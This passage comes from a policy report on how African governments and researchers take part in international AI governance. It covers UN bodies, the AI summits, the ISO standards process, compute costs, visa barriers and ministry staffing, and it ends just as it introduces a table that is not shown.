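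The co-chairs' summary reduced the request further. Its four areas of emerging agreement, set out in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, describe "sustained investment" as essential but mention no fund, amount or donor. This is unsurprising in a summary of common ground, since the governments most able to pay had not agreed to pay.

The summary kept much more of a related idea, that the next divide would be about the capacity to shape AI. The G77 had argued this, and the panel had said much the same. The summary calls for building "capacity, not access alone". African governments can use that phrase in later negotiations, for instance to argue that an offer of free chatbot subscriptions does not count as help with AI capacity, but the phrase does not commit anyone to provide funding.

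A small African safety institute could be a modest first step. If donors ever raised $3 billion, less than 0.1% of it each year would cover the institute's running costs. African ministers would have to ask for an institute, but they did not do so in the second-day speeches.

### The New York session and Guterres's deadline

The second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, alongside a UN forum on science and technology. It should have more influence on later decisions than the first, because the co-chairs have to consult governments and agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. Governments will therefore negotiate over wording, which they did not do with the Geneva summary, and African delegations can try to change phrases they object to.

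Those understandings will feed into the UN's review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that first called for the panel and the Dialogue. The review will take place during the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027, and the Assembly may then decide whether both bodies continue. African governments hold 54 of the 193 votes, so they could do a lot to preserve the two bodies or change their terms.

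Research ICT Africa wants African delegations to arrive with a coordinated position that treats the African Union's AI strategy as the region's reference point. That would help them on data and development but give them little to work with on testing, because the strategy does not require any. Orembo advises using the time before the New York meeting to produce evidence from African settings and get African languages into international safety tests.

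In its submission, the African Observatory proposes that the panel appraise the evidence region by region, including evidence on how people test AI systems for safety. Delegates could adopt this proposal almost unchanged, and the panel could carry it out within its present mandate, perhaps as one of its short briefs. A chapter on Africa would be thin at first, but it would show donors and universities which studies are missing.

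On 23 November 2026, Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. His term ends on 31 December, so his successor would have to take up the idea almost at once. American objections to the panel, a much weaker body, suggest that the United States would object to this proposal too.

Some governments are exploring a treaty by another route. Bahrain's minister said in Geneva that his country was leading preparations, with the Digital Cooperation Organization, for a study of such a treaty. The organization's members include Ghana, Morocco, Nigeria and Rwanda. A treaty would bind only the states that ratified it, so it would have little power over the companies that build frontier models unless the United States and China were among them.

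### Africans at the AI summits

The AI summits began with far fewer countries than belong to the UN. Britain invited 27 other countries and the European Union to Bletchley Park in November 2023, and Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African states to sign the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories recognised that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and agreed that countries should study the risks together.

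At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed on the main declaration. None of the ten countries was African, but Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed a separate statement by ministers. Sixteen AI companies, none of them African, promised to publish safety policies for their most capable models.

Segun and colleagues mention a 2024 safety summit in Kenya as well, but no African country has hosted a summit in this series.

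The Paris summit of February 2025 was far more open. Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa and the African Union Commission were among about 60 signatories to its statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused to sign. In New Delhi a year later, 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States, initially endorsed the final declaration.

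African attendance grew as the summits moved away from safety. Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit, France the AI Action Summit and India the AI Impact Summit. The hosts chose this change in focus, and there is no sign that African governments pushed for it. Only three African governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, which dealt most directly with severe risks. More signed the broader texts of later summits because the hosts invited more countries.

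Signing a summit declaration is also weak evidence that a government influenced it. Host governments usually draft the declaration with their closest partners and then circulate it to the rest, so governments invited late have little chance to change the wording. Among the early summits, African countries gained most clearly from Bletchley, where attendance led to a role in a scientific report.

### The New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments

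India also persuaded AI companies, including large American developers and Indian start-ups, to make two voluntary promises at the New Delhi summit. The companies promised to share anonymous, aggregated information about how people use AI, to help governments plan for changes in jobs and skills, and to strengthen tests of how well their systems work across languages and cultures, particularly in the Global South.

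The promise on testing is as close as any summit text has come to what Orembo and the African white paper recommend. The companies that made it acknowledge that a result in English may not hold in Hausa. But the promise is voluntary, and each company decides which languages to test and how much to publish. A company could keep the promise by testing in Hindi and Spanish but in no African language. It could also test whether a model answers questions correctly but not whether the model refuses dangerous ones.

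Companies have done some relevant work since February, but it is hard to credit the commitments with much of it. Microsoft publishes quarterly estimates of AI use, and its president, Brad Smith, used them in Geneva to warn that the gap between the Global North and South was growing. But the company had started publishing such estimates before the summit. OpenAI and Anthropic had also already reported how well some models answer general-knowledge questions in Swahili and Yoruba, but those results don't measure the models' safeguards.

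The free credits that four companies gave the TukaBench researchers were more useful because they helped pay for independent safety tests. But outsiders designed those tests and published the results, and no company seems to have released a comparable study of its own under the commitments. There also appears to be no public record of what each signatory has done.

In its submission to the UN, the African Observatory calls stronger implementation of the commitments "essential". One simple improvement would be for the summit's host to publish a yearly table of each company's safety results by language. Switzerland, which plans to host the next summit in 2027, could ask for the figures in advance. A blank row for Amharic, for example, would cause a company some embarrassment, which is about the only penalty for breaking a voluntary commitment.

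### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley agreed to support a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI, with Bengio as its chair. It became the International AI Safety Report. The first full edition appeared in January 2025, before the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026, before the New Delhi summit.

Attending Bletchley allowed each government to nominate an expert to advise on the report. The advisory panel for the first edition had members from 30 countries, the European Union, the UN and the OECD. The African members were Nusu Mwamanzi of Kenya, Olubunmi Ajala of Nigeria and Crystal Rugege of Rwanda, and the other 51 African states were not represented.

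The advisers commented on drafts, but the independent experts who wrote the report decided what went into it. Okolo was one of these experts. She worked in Washington at the time and later co-wrote the paper on severe risk with Ireri and colleagues. An African perspective could therefore reach the text through a writer no African government had chosen, perhaps more directly than through the three official nominees.

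The UN panel gives African scientists a stronger formal position than the International AI Safety Report does. Eight of the panel's 40 members are from African countries, and they share responsibility for its whole report. The members must broadly agree on the contents, but none has to endorse every point. The International AI Safety Report covers dangerous capabilities and how to test for them in more depth, while the UN panel must also cover benefits, jobs, schools and human rights in a single summary.

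Because Bengio works on both projects, it is easier to carry findings from one to the other. He told UN News before the Geneva meeting that scientists cannot yet guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm (allAfrica's *Global Push for AI Governance Amid Warnings of 'Catastrophic Harm'* (2026)). Both reports draw on published research, so a team in Addis Ababa that tested a new model's safeguards in Amharic could get its results into both without belonging to either panel.

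## How technical standards are written and who votes on them

Companies can usually choose whether to follow a technical standard, but a parliament can refer to it in a law, and a bank or hospital can write it into a contract. Suppliers then have to follow it, even in countries that had no part in drafting it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) says future AI regulation may work this way. A standard that called for testing models in Amharic could therefore become binding on companies, unlike a finding about Amharic in a UN report.

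ISO and IEC write their AI standards together in a committee called SC 42, part of their larger joint committee on information technology, JTC 1. SC 42's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which covers managing AI. An organisation that follows it must assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, check its own work and correct what goes wrong. Private auditors can then certify the organisation.

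The certificate covers procedures and does not set a minimum level of performance for a model. A hospital chain could hold one while using a chatbot that fails in Hausa if its risk assessment overlooked the language and the auditor did not notice.

### From proposal to publication

ISO/IEC 42001 took more than four years to develop. The table combines dates from ISO/IEC JTC 1's (2024) history of SC 42 with ISO and IEC's general procedure.

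| Stage | Date for ISO/IEC 42001 | What a national standards body can do |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary study | October 2019 to April 2020 | Argue about whether the world needs the standard and what it should cover |
| Proposal | Project plan approved October 2020 | Vote on starting the project and nominate experts |
| Working draft | 2020–2023 | Have its experts write and dispute the text |
| Committee draft | 2020–2023 | Send comments with replacement wording |
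| Draft international standard | 2020–2023 | Vote, and send further comments |
| Final draft | 2020–2023 | Vote yes or no, with only editorial changes still possible |
| Publication | December 2023 | Adopt the standard at home and propose amendments |

Suppose Uganda's standards bureau had wanted every organisation to record which languages its users speak and whether anyone had tested its AI system in them. A Ugandan expert in the working group could have written this requirement into the first draft, which members settle by discussion rather than by vote. At the committee draft stage, the bureau could have proposed it in a formal comment, which the group would have had to answer. At the final draft stage, the bureau could only have voted to accept or reject the whole document.

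A new project needs the support of two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and at least five of them must nominate experts. The draft international standard and the final draft also each need a two-thirds majority, and either fails if more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. A negative vote counts only if the body gives technical reasons for it.

### African votes in the AI committee

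ISO has 174 members, one per country. According to ISO, full members can vote, while correspondent members attend meetings as observers. Within SC 42, a full member can be a participating member or an observing member. Participating members must vote and are expected to contribute, and observing members receive the documents and may comment.

SC 42 had 49 participating and 26 observing members in September 2025, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). An older list of 39 participating members includes five African countries, which together had 13% of the votes: the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Egypt, Rwanda, Uganda and Zimbabwe. If all five have stayed and no other African body has joined, their share is now about 10%. African countries would need 14 of the 49 votes to match their 28% share of seats in the UN General Assembly.

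Observing members add to this share only in votes on the draft international standard and the final draft, which are open to any full member of ISO. Votes from non-participating members don't count towards the two-thirds majority, but they do count towards the quarter of negative votes that can stop a draft. If only the 49 participating members voted, 13 negative votes would stop it. Five African bodies would need eight allies, or votes from African bodies outside the committee.

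The five could do more at the start of a project, because there are exactly enough of them to nominate the experts that a new proposal requires. They would still have to persuade others to vote for it.

The parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1, also has few African members. Of the 25 participating members it listed for its May 2026 meeting in São Paulo, two were African: Nigeria and South Africa.

### Who writes the drafts

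Votes matter less than drafting because most of the text is settled before the first formal ballot. More than 800 experts work in SC 42. Its business plan doesn't break them down by country, but it lists who holds the committee's 19 official posts. The United States and Ireland have four each, Japan has three and Britain has two. Australia, China, France, Italy, South Africa and Switzerland have one each. Ireland has fewer people than most African countries, so a small population doesn't prevent a country from holding these posts.

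Avashlin Moodley, a South African, jointly leads the group on natural language processing on behalf of ISO's committee on language. This is probably the most useful post in SC 42 for African languages. The group is working on standards for language tasks and how to evaluate them, plans to propose one on building and maintaining collections of text, and may later cover bias. A rule that developers report results separately for each language would fit in this work, but Moodley has to be neutral as a convenor, so other African experts would have to propose it.

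Each draft also has a project editor, who maintains the text and works through the comments. SC 42 reappointed editors for 11 documents in October 2020. Four posts went to Britain, two each to Germany and France, and one each to China, India and Japan. The Indian editor, Gautam Banerjee, worked on a standard for managing big data analytics that India had proposed in 2018. SC 42 approved the project a year later, and the standard was published in 2022. An African body could take the same route, but it would need an editor who could give time to the work for several years.

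In rich countries, companies often pay for the time their employees spend on standards work. The American committee that prepares positions for SC 42 includes IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence*. These companies employ people who know a lot about AI, and they have a commercial interest in how the standards are worded. An African standards bureau has few such companies to draw on and would have to ask universities for experts or pay people itself.

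Nominated experts do not always contribute. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *List of Experts registered in sub-groups of JTC 1/SC 42* records at least three people who offered to contribute to particular standards and then gave "no further response". India has far more AI specialists than any African country, so African standards bureaus should expect the same problem.

An organisation can also influence SC 42 without a vote. ISO lists 29 outside organisations with liaison status, which lets them see documents and send experts. Many are European, including the European Commission, the European Parliament and a trade union confederation, and none is African. The OECD used its liaison status to propose a project that SC 42 has since accepted. The African Union could apply for the same status, which would take much less work than getting another dozen national standards bureaus to join.

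### Safety institutes as an alternative

ISO's procedure is slow compared with the pace of AI development. GPT-4 did not exist when SC 42 approved the project for ISO/IEC 42001. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) predicts that SC 42 will not keep up with AI development and finds that most of its members lack deep technical expertise in AI. It also describes the committee as more legitimate than the alternatives, partly because countries such as Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia participate actively.

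One proposed remedy is for AI safety institutes to write standards themselves. They would probably work faster and know more about frontier models. But this would be worse for African governments, because any full member of ISO can join SC 42, whereas Kenya is the only African member of the institutes' network. It would be better for the institutes to send their testing methods to SC 42 as drafts, which other countries could still change.

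### The International Telecommunication Union

The ITU is a UN agency whose members are governments. African countries make up 54 of its 194 member states, a much larger share than in SC 42. Companies can also join and submit drafts, but only governments can vote.

The ITU calls its standards "recommendations", and they are not binding until a government adopts them. A study group can approve those that affect policy or regulation only if no government at the meeting objects, so one African delegate can block such a recommendation. No African body has as much power in ISO, though a government that objected often would soon lose goodwill.

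The ITU is less suited to testing models than its membership might suggest, because it grew out of telegraphs and telephones and its standards deal mostly with networks and the services that run over them. It also does much besides writing standards. Its *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) groups its AI activities under solutions, skills, and standards and policy.

African governments submit papers on AI. In August 2026, for example, Senegal sent an ITU study group a contribution on turning research into recommendations for ethical AI in francophone Africa (ITU, *From research to governance*, 2026). But that group belongs to the ITU's development sector, which produces guidance for governments. To change a technical standard, Senegal would have to submit proposed wording to the standards sector.

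### The African Organisation for Standardisation

The African Organisation for Standardisation (ARSO), an intergovernmental body based in Nairobi, writes common standards for the continent, mainly to support trade. If Ghana and Kenya test a product against the same standard, a company can sell it in both countries without paying for two sets of tests. ARSO's *13th Continental Essay Competition Concept Note* (2025) points out that the African free trade agreement calls on governments to adopt ARSO's harmonised standards. This gives ARSO a stronger legal basis than the African Union's AI strategy has, although governments still have to adopt the standards.

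The African Organisation for Standardisation (ARSO) does not appear to have an AI standard, published or in progress. It has concentrated on standards for goods, and few African AI products cross borders yet.

On 9 October 2025 ARSO and ISO signed the Kigali Agreement, which is meant to speed up the adoption of international standards across Africa, according to ISO (2025). More adoption would help exporters. But if African bodies adopted AI standards faster without writing more of them, they would be applying other countries' choices sooner.

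The AI centre that Eswatini's standards authority launched with AICE Africa in October 2026 is closer to practical testing. It is supposed to train people to assess and certify AI systems, and allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* (2026) reports plans for a laboratory that would evaluate systems against local conditions. If built, the laboratory would also need test criteria that an ISO standard on management procedures would not provide, such as how often a model may give dangerous advice in siSwati.

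### How European standards reach Africa

The EU's AI Act sets general duties, such as managing risks and using suitable data, and leaves much of the technical detail to standards. A European committee called JTC 21 writes them. It has more than 300 experts from over 20 countries, according to the ITU. Once the European Commission formally accepts a standard, regulators assume that a company following it meets the matching legal duty unless they have evidence otherwise. This is called a "presumption of conformity".

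If a Nairobi company sells a German employer software that ranks job applicants, the EU AI Act treats that software as high-risk. The company may ignore the European standards, but it must then prove compliance another way, which would probably cost more in legal fees and paperwork. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not solve this problem, because JTC 21 has been writing a separate quality management standard to fit the Act.

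The standards could also affect companies that never export. A regulator in Lusaka with three specialists might sensibly copy a finished European standard before trying to write its own. It would get a detailed text at little cost, but the text would assume well-staffed regulators and accredited testing bodies, and its drafters would have had little reason to consider Zambian languages such as Bemba.

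African bodies have no vote in JTC 21, but they can influence it indirectly. ISO and its European counterpart can develop a text jointly under the Vienna Agreement. SC 42's business plan mentions joint ballots with JTC 21 on a series of documents about AI in safety-critical equipment, so a comment from Egypt on one of those drafts could also change the European text. Britain's position is easier because its standards body, BSI, uses one national committee to follow both SC 42 and JTC 21.

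European organisations that represent workers and other under-represented groups get help to take part. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) tracks work in both committees, so an African regulator could use it as a free guide to upcoming standards.

### What participation costs and whether support helps

The largest cost of taking part is usually skilled people's time. SC 42 had 61 active projects in 2025 and met twice a year, with many calls in between. As a rough example, if a specialist on $60,000 a year spent a third of her time on two or three projects, that time would cost $20,000. Two trips abroad might add $8,000. About half of the 250 or so people at SC 42's main meetings attend online, which avoids travel costs. None of its in-person main meetings up to 2025 took place in Africa.

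A standards bureau also has to divide its effort between AI and other subjects. Rwanda is a participating member of 28 ISO committees, according to the Rwanda Standards Board's *List of EACS/TCs with Liaison committee*. For a small agency, work on food or building material standards may protect more people this year than work on AI standards.

ISO and IEC run several schemes to support participation. IEC pairs experienced members with newer ones, and IEC's *Participation and engagement* describes a partnership between Brazil and Cabo Verde that included work on raising awareness. These activities are weaker evidence of influence than a changed clause in a standard would be. SC 42 credits outreach for recent growth in its membership and says that a third of its members come from developing countries. Its participating membership rose from 31 in 2020 to 49 in 2025, but governments everywhere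 also became more interested in AI over those years, so outreach may explain only part of the increase.

An ISO committee on toilets that work without sewers offers better evidence. ANSI's *Participation ISO/PC 305 Sustainable Non-sewered Sanitation Systems* lists at least 17 African participating members. Senegal shared the secretariat with the United States under an ISO scheme that pairs a developing country's standards body with a more experienced one. African standards bodies evidently join in large numbers when a subject matters at home and they have help. The Gates Foundation had spent heavily on developing such toilets, so this committee may have had more outside support than an AI committee would get.

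Africans have also reached senior posts elsewhere in ISO. Uganda's bureau runs an ISO subcommittee, and Eddy Njoroge of Kenya is a former ISO president. Another Kenyan, Caroline Outa, chairs the committee that writes ISO's rules for testing and certification, according to The Star's *Kenya champions global trade standards at ISO assembly in Kigali* (2025). Her committee shares a working group with SC 42 on how to certify AI systems. African standards bureaus therefore already have people who understand ISO procedure, and mainly need to pair them with AI experts.

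### Joining, adapting or writing regional standards

Joining SC 42 offers the widest influence, since a changed clause applies wherever people use the standard. It is also the slowest option, and a bureau that joined without sending experts would gain little. African bureaus would do best to divide a few projects among themselves. Besides language processing, health is a good choice. SC 42's joint health group plans criteria for deciding when a clinic is ready to use AI, and a risk management framework for health software that does not count as a medical device. Kenya's device regulator declined to oversee Penda Health's AI assistant for much the same reason, and the trials there produced evidence that few other countries have.

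Adopting an international standard with local changes is faster and cheaper. Kenya could adopt ISO/IEC 42001 and add a requirement to test public-facing systems in Swahili. Under World Trade Organization rules, governments should generally base technical regulations on international standards, except where a standard would be ineffective or inappropriate. But each change makes a foreign certificate less useful. If 20 African countries added 20 different tests, a Ghanaian start-up would suffer more than Microsoft, which can afford the paperwork. A ministry can avoid this by accepting the ordinary certificate and asking for the language test in its own contract.

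A regional standard would prevent those 20 versions. ARSO has too few AI specialists to rewrite what SC 42 has already published, and foreign developers might ignore a long African rulebook. ARSO could more realistically write a short standard for testing a model's safeguards in African languages. It would specify how many prompts to use, who checks the translations, how many native speakers grade the answers, and how to report off-target replies separately from refusals. Researchers have already worked out most of this in the language tests of 2026. African members could later propose the text to SC 42, as India did with its standard on big data.

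## Computing power, visas, staff and other practical barriers

A few specialists could write a standard for testing models in African languages, but running the tests would take computing power. Getting foreign governments to act on the results would require visas, officials with time to prepare, and meetings where an African contribution can change the outcome.

### Africa's share of computing power

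Governments can vote without computing power, so a shortage of it mainly stops people from producing evidence. AI models usually run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Africa has about 19% of the world's people but only around 0.2% of its AI computing resources, according to an analyst's estimate in The Guardian Nigeria's *African infrastructure boom fails to close global 'compute' gap*.

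Africa's data centre capacity is growing, but no faster than the rest of the world's. Radio Algérie's *Africa on Track to Triple Its Data Center Capacity by 2030* (2026) reports industry figures of 360 megawatts in operation, 238 under construction and 656 planned. If companies build all of it, capacity will more than triple by 2030. But TechAfrica News (2026) reports a forecast that world capacity will quadruple over the same period, so Africa's share, now about 0.6%, will probably stay flat or fall. South Africa has roughly 70% of the African total, according to TechCabal Insights' *Can Nigeria's data centres power Africa's AI future?*. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) reports that electricity takes the longest to secure for a new data centre, longer than capital or chips.

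An evaluator in Lagos doesn't need a local data centre, because she can rent a GPU in Virginia. The main exception is work with confidential material such as patient records, which may have to stay in the country. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* puts the median advertised price in November 2026 at $1.60 an hour for GPUs of the 2020–2023 generation, such as Nvidia's A100 and H100, and $5.45 for the newest ones. Amazon charges more, at $5.97 an hour for each H100 in a prepaid block (IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) has the current figure). SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that H100 rents rose 40% as demand for AI services surged in 2026.

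### What a safety test costs

Projects often need little hardware. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. One, a speech recognition study by the Ugandan organisation Sunbird AI, used about 20 GPU-hours.

The table estimates the computing cost of that study and of several kinds of safety test. For rented GPUs, the estimates range from the median price of $1.60 an hour to Amazon's $5.97. For a company's paid interface, they use $5 per million tokens (short chunks of text) sent to the model and $25 per million tokens the model writes. All figures except Sunbird's 20 hours and the rental prices are illustrative.

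| Test | Assumed use | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sunbird's speech study | 20 GPU-hours | $32–$119 |
| The GSMA benchmark's 4,216 tests on a large downloadable model | 8 GPUs for 10 hours | $128–$478 |
| The same tests through a paid interface, with short answers | 500 tokens in and 1,000 out per test | About $120 |
| The same, with long reasoning before each answer | 500 tokens in and 10,000 out per test | About $1,100 |
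| Retraining a downloadable model to remove its safeguards before testing | 8 GPUs for a week | $2,150–$8,020 |
| 1,000 attempts at long tasks by an AI agent | 2 million tokens each, at an average of $5 per million | $10,000 |

A university department could afford the first four. Even with long reasoning, running the model would cost less than paying three native speakers roughly $2,500 to grade every answer. Running the short version on 20 models four times a year would cost about $9,600 in computing and $200,000 in grading, so a team would need to limit human grading to a sample of the answers.

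Tests of AI agents are harder to afford because the model works through many steps and testers have to repeat each task. Testing in Amharic would also cost more than testing in English, since models split Amharic script into more tokens. Building a frontier model for comparison is unaffordable. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) cites a forecast that training costs will reach $1 billion by 2027.

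In another of the 12 projects, a Barcelona team tested AI on fetal ultrasound scans from hospitals in Algeria, Egypt, Ghana, Malawi and Uganda. Ten co-authors from African institutions are credited with collecting images, but none had a role in the design or analysis. Hardware was clearly not the obstacle, because the team ran the study on a single consumer-grade GPU.

### Who can pay, and what donors have tried

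The best-known figure on access to computing power comes from *Only five percent of Africa's AI talent has the compute power* (Tsado and Lee, 2024), which covered 11,000 data scientists on Zindi, the contest platform that Lee founded. About 1% had GPUs at work, and 4% could pay to rent them, mostly with budgets of around $1,000 a month. The other 95% used ordinary laptops or Google's free service, which limits what they can run.

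Tsado and Lee say that $1,000 a month buys about two hours a day on an A100. That is $17 an hour, ten times the current median price. Unless they meant a machine with several GPUs, the same money would now buy about 20 hours a day. The shortage they describe is still real, because a student may not have even $30 to spare or a payment card that works in dollars. Buying a GPU is even harder, since GSMA's *Bridging the new digital divide* puts the price at 75% of Kenya's annual GDP per person and 69% of Senegal's.

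Donors and cloud companies often respond with free credits, which have paid for useful work such as AfroBench, a set of general ability tests covering 64 African languages. But AfroBench relied on credits from two providers, and a similar project, IrokoBench, combined five short-term sources, each with its own application. Adan and colleagues found that none of the 12 projects had standing infrastructure for testing later models, so a team that can test this year's model may be unable to test its replacement.

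Tsado and Lee would prefer donors to buy GPUs and install them in Africa rather than give credits for renting them. They estimate that $1 million in credits would support ten start-ups for two years, while the same sum spent on local machines would support 15 for at least five years, with twice the daily use. Their estimate for credits assumes a very high rental price, about $33 an hour, which makes buying look better than it probably is. Another advantage of local machines is that Africans learn to run them.

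Computing equipment also needs staff and electricity. Korir, Mwangi and colleagues (2026) asked 67 research institutions to rate their own computing for *Mapping Scientific Computing to Power Research, Big Data, and AI in Africa*. The average was 40.1% of the maximum score, and GPUs, software and internet connections were among the weakest areas. Purchases can take so long that the grant expires or the supplier's quotation lapses. Korir and colleagues recommend installing equipment only after the site can show who will run it, help its users and pay the running costs.

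The new facilities have been slow to arrive. Zimbabwean billionaire Strive Masiyiwa's company, Cassava Technologies, planned to open its first GPU cluster in South Africa by June 2025, according to Nanyang Technological University (2025). In March 2026 the company was still "deploying" it, according to its *Cassava scales African AI Infrastructure with NVIDIA-Powered AI Factories*, with Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria to follow. Masiyiwa has said that most African universities already have access to Cassava's computing power, IT-Online reports, but the survey results suggest that many are not yet getting much use from it.

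Some of the new capacity is meant for people who can't pay. The Rockefeller Foundation (2025) arranged access to Cassava's machines for grantees in eight African countries. A new foundation in Kigali also offers computing grants, according to Billionaires.Africa's *Billionaire Strive Masiyiwa's Cassava Technologies backs new African AI foundation* (2026).

The University of Cape Town is building a shared computing cluster for African researchers. In March, it set a target of opening the cluster within 12 months, with 100 users in the first year and 300 by the end of the third (University of Cape Town, *UCT to lead Africa's first higher education dedicated AI compute initiative*, 2026). Researchers with unreliable internet will be able to submit a job and collect the results when their connection returns, which suits safety tests well.

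In May the African Compute Initiative was still at the design stage. Thwani (2026), in *African Compute Initiative's inception workshop advances shared vision for AI infrastructure*, reports a systems administrator's warning that a cluster loses the most value in its first 18 months, so a late start wastes much of the investment. The planners also have to decide who gets to use the machines first. Equal waiting times would help a small team with one urgent test, while equal shares for each university could leave some machines idle.

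### Visas and conference travel

A visa refusal can keep a researcher from attending a conference even when reviewers have accepted her paper and a sponsor has paid her fare. She can still publish, but she misses the conversations in which people find collaborators and decide what to study next. In 2024, Schengen countries refused nearly half of the short-stay visa applications made in Nigeria, Ghana and Senegal, compared with about 15% worldwide, according to the European Commission. These figures include tourists and people visiting relatives. There seems to be no published rate for AI researchers, who may be refused less often because they have employers and invitations.

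African researchers still have trouble getting visas for AI conferences. Canada refused visas to dozens of people who planned to attend Black in AI's events in 2018 and 2019, when NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, met there. In 2025 NeurIPS added a second site in Mexico City for about 500 people, partly because of visa problems. The second site helps only some Africans, because many need a visa for Mexico too. In *Visa Information 2025*, NeurIPS told people who needed a visa for the main site in San Diego to buy an in-person registration before generating an invitation letter, so they had to pay before they knew whether they could go.

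Travel grants cover the cost of attending conferences. *BAI's NeurIPS Workshop and Travel Grant Program* (2025) reports that Black in AI spent more than $2 million over eight years to bring over 600 researchers to major conferences, or roughly $3,300 each. Black in AI paused the grants in 2025 to review them. Grants do little for applicants if visa officers doubt that they will go home. Canada turned down a Russian student for this reason, in a case the journalist Katarina Zimmer described in *The Scientist*.

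Moving the conference to Africa can work better. ICLR, another leading AI conference, chose Addis Ababa for 2020, but the pandemic forced it online. It met in 2023 in Kigali, Rwanda, which lets all Africans enter without arranging a visa in advance. The following year it went to Vienna, so the benefit lasted for one meeting. The Deep Learning Indaba meets in Africa every year, so Africans can rely on it more to meet one another, but it attracts fewer of the foreign researchers who decide what the big laboratories work on. Distance need not keep foreigners away, since Okolo and Raji report that the 2025 AI summit in Kigali drew over 2,000 delegates from almost 100 countries.

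In 2025 the United States barred or restricted visitors from several African countries but exempted diplomats travelling to the UN. If similar rules apply when the Global Dialogue meets in New York in May 2027, a minister from one of those countries could attend, but a researcher who had tested AI models might be unable to. The researcher could speak by video but would miss the informal conversations outside the sessions, where delegates often settle wording.

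### Officials and their time

Staff shortages weaken countries that already take part in international AI talks. Nobody appears to have counted how many officials cover AI in African ministries or UN missions. In most African governments the ICT ministry handles AI, and the MIT Kuo Sharper Center describes that ministry as far from the centre of power. An ICT official who wants her government to take a new position on AI may therefore have to persuade the foreign ministry before she can promote it abroad.

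Kenya's government takes part in nine organisations and processes that deal with AI: the Global Dialogue, the AI summits, the international network, the ITU, UNESCO, the Commonwealth, the African Union, the East African Community and Smart Africa. If each required 20 working days a year of reading, consulting colleagues and attending meetings, the total would be 180 days, most of one official's working year.

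A ministry with few staff has to choose which international meetings to attend, and the most prominent are not always the most important. The Council of Europe's AI convention is the first binding international treaty on the subject. Okolo and Raji report that Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped negotiate it, although none is in Europe. They name no African negotiator, and no African government had signed by July 2025. Some governments may have judged that a European treaty mattered little to them, and others may never have considered it because they had so few staff.

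Hiring more people depends on finding candidates who know the subject. For *Building Capacity for Artificial Intelligence in Africa* (2025), Aryee, Davies and colleagues surveyed 156 people in Ghana, Kenya, Namibia, Rwanda and Zambia, mostly students and staff reached through universities. Only 14% said their country had a national AI policy or strategy, and 69% were unsure. Yet about 84% were in Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda or Zambia, all of which Okolo and Raji list as having a strategy or draft policy by July 2025. Almost half of the respondents were unfamiliar with AI policy altogether.

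More than half of the answers came from Ghana and many from people under 25, so the survey provides little evidence about serving officials. It suggests that a ministry can't assume a computer science graduate will know the rules. Among respondents, 76% asked for industry partnerships and internships. A ministry could offer something similar by taking on a graduate for six months to follow one negotiation and brief the delegation.

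### Working languages and late documents

Delegates who attend a negotiation may still be unable to influence a text that they received late or in their third language. The UN has six official languages, including Arabic, English and French, but not Portuguese or Swahili. Informal drafting sessions usually take place in English without interpreters. This puts a negotiator from Maputo or Dakar at a disadvantage when the wording is easiest to change.

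Machine translation has made background reading much easier, at least in Portuguese and French. It is less reliable at distinguishing what a government "should" do from what it "shall" do, so a ministry still needs someone who can check the important clauses.

The UN Scientific Panel published its first report on a Wednesday, and the Geneva meeting opened the following Monday. A ministry had three working days to read the report, consult specialists and revise its minister's speech. The short notice may be one reason the African speakers on the second day did not take up the panel's suggestion about regional institutes. More staff would help a little, but publishing the report a month earlier would have helped every delegation at no extra cost. To do that, the UN would have had to appoint the panel sooner.

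### Invitation without influence

Organisers sometimes invite African speakers and list them in the programme mainly to make a decision look legitimate, then publish a text that was already written. Okolo and Raji object to asking governments to sign agreements "after they have been drafted". Marie-Therese Png, who co-wrote *Decolonial AI*, calls the wider problem a "paradox of participation", in which people from the Global South get a formal place but no say over priorities or money.

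Adan and colleagues ask who designs an AI test, meaning who chooses the harms, tasks and scoring, and who controls the computers, data, funding and access to models. African teams controlled both the design and the resources in only two of the 12 projects, one of them Sunbird's. Those were also the only two that Adan and colleagues rated highly independent. The link is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence.

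The most revealing example of these barriers is the international network's third joint exercise, in July 2025, which tested AI agents. Kenya's team had a larger role than in the multilingual tests. It wrote new tasks and tools on fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated and annotated material in Swahili, and contributed to the cybersecurity analysis. But Singapore and Britain led the exercise, and of the four other institutes that contributed substantially to its design, Kenya's is the only one with no record of running a model. The automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili, and Kenya's team, which was best placed to notice mistakes in Swahili, did not control it.

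Adan and colleagues say Kenya has a permanent evaluation team and a multi-year mandate, but they found no record of dedicated computing power. At the prices above, running its own tasks might have cost Kenya a few thousand dollars. Kenya may also have chosen this division of labour. Canada, which is much richer, also has no record of running models in any of the three exercises.

Four signs help distinguish influence from participation for show. The table applies them to Kenya's role in the agent tests and to African governments at the 2026 Global Dialogue.

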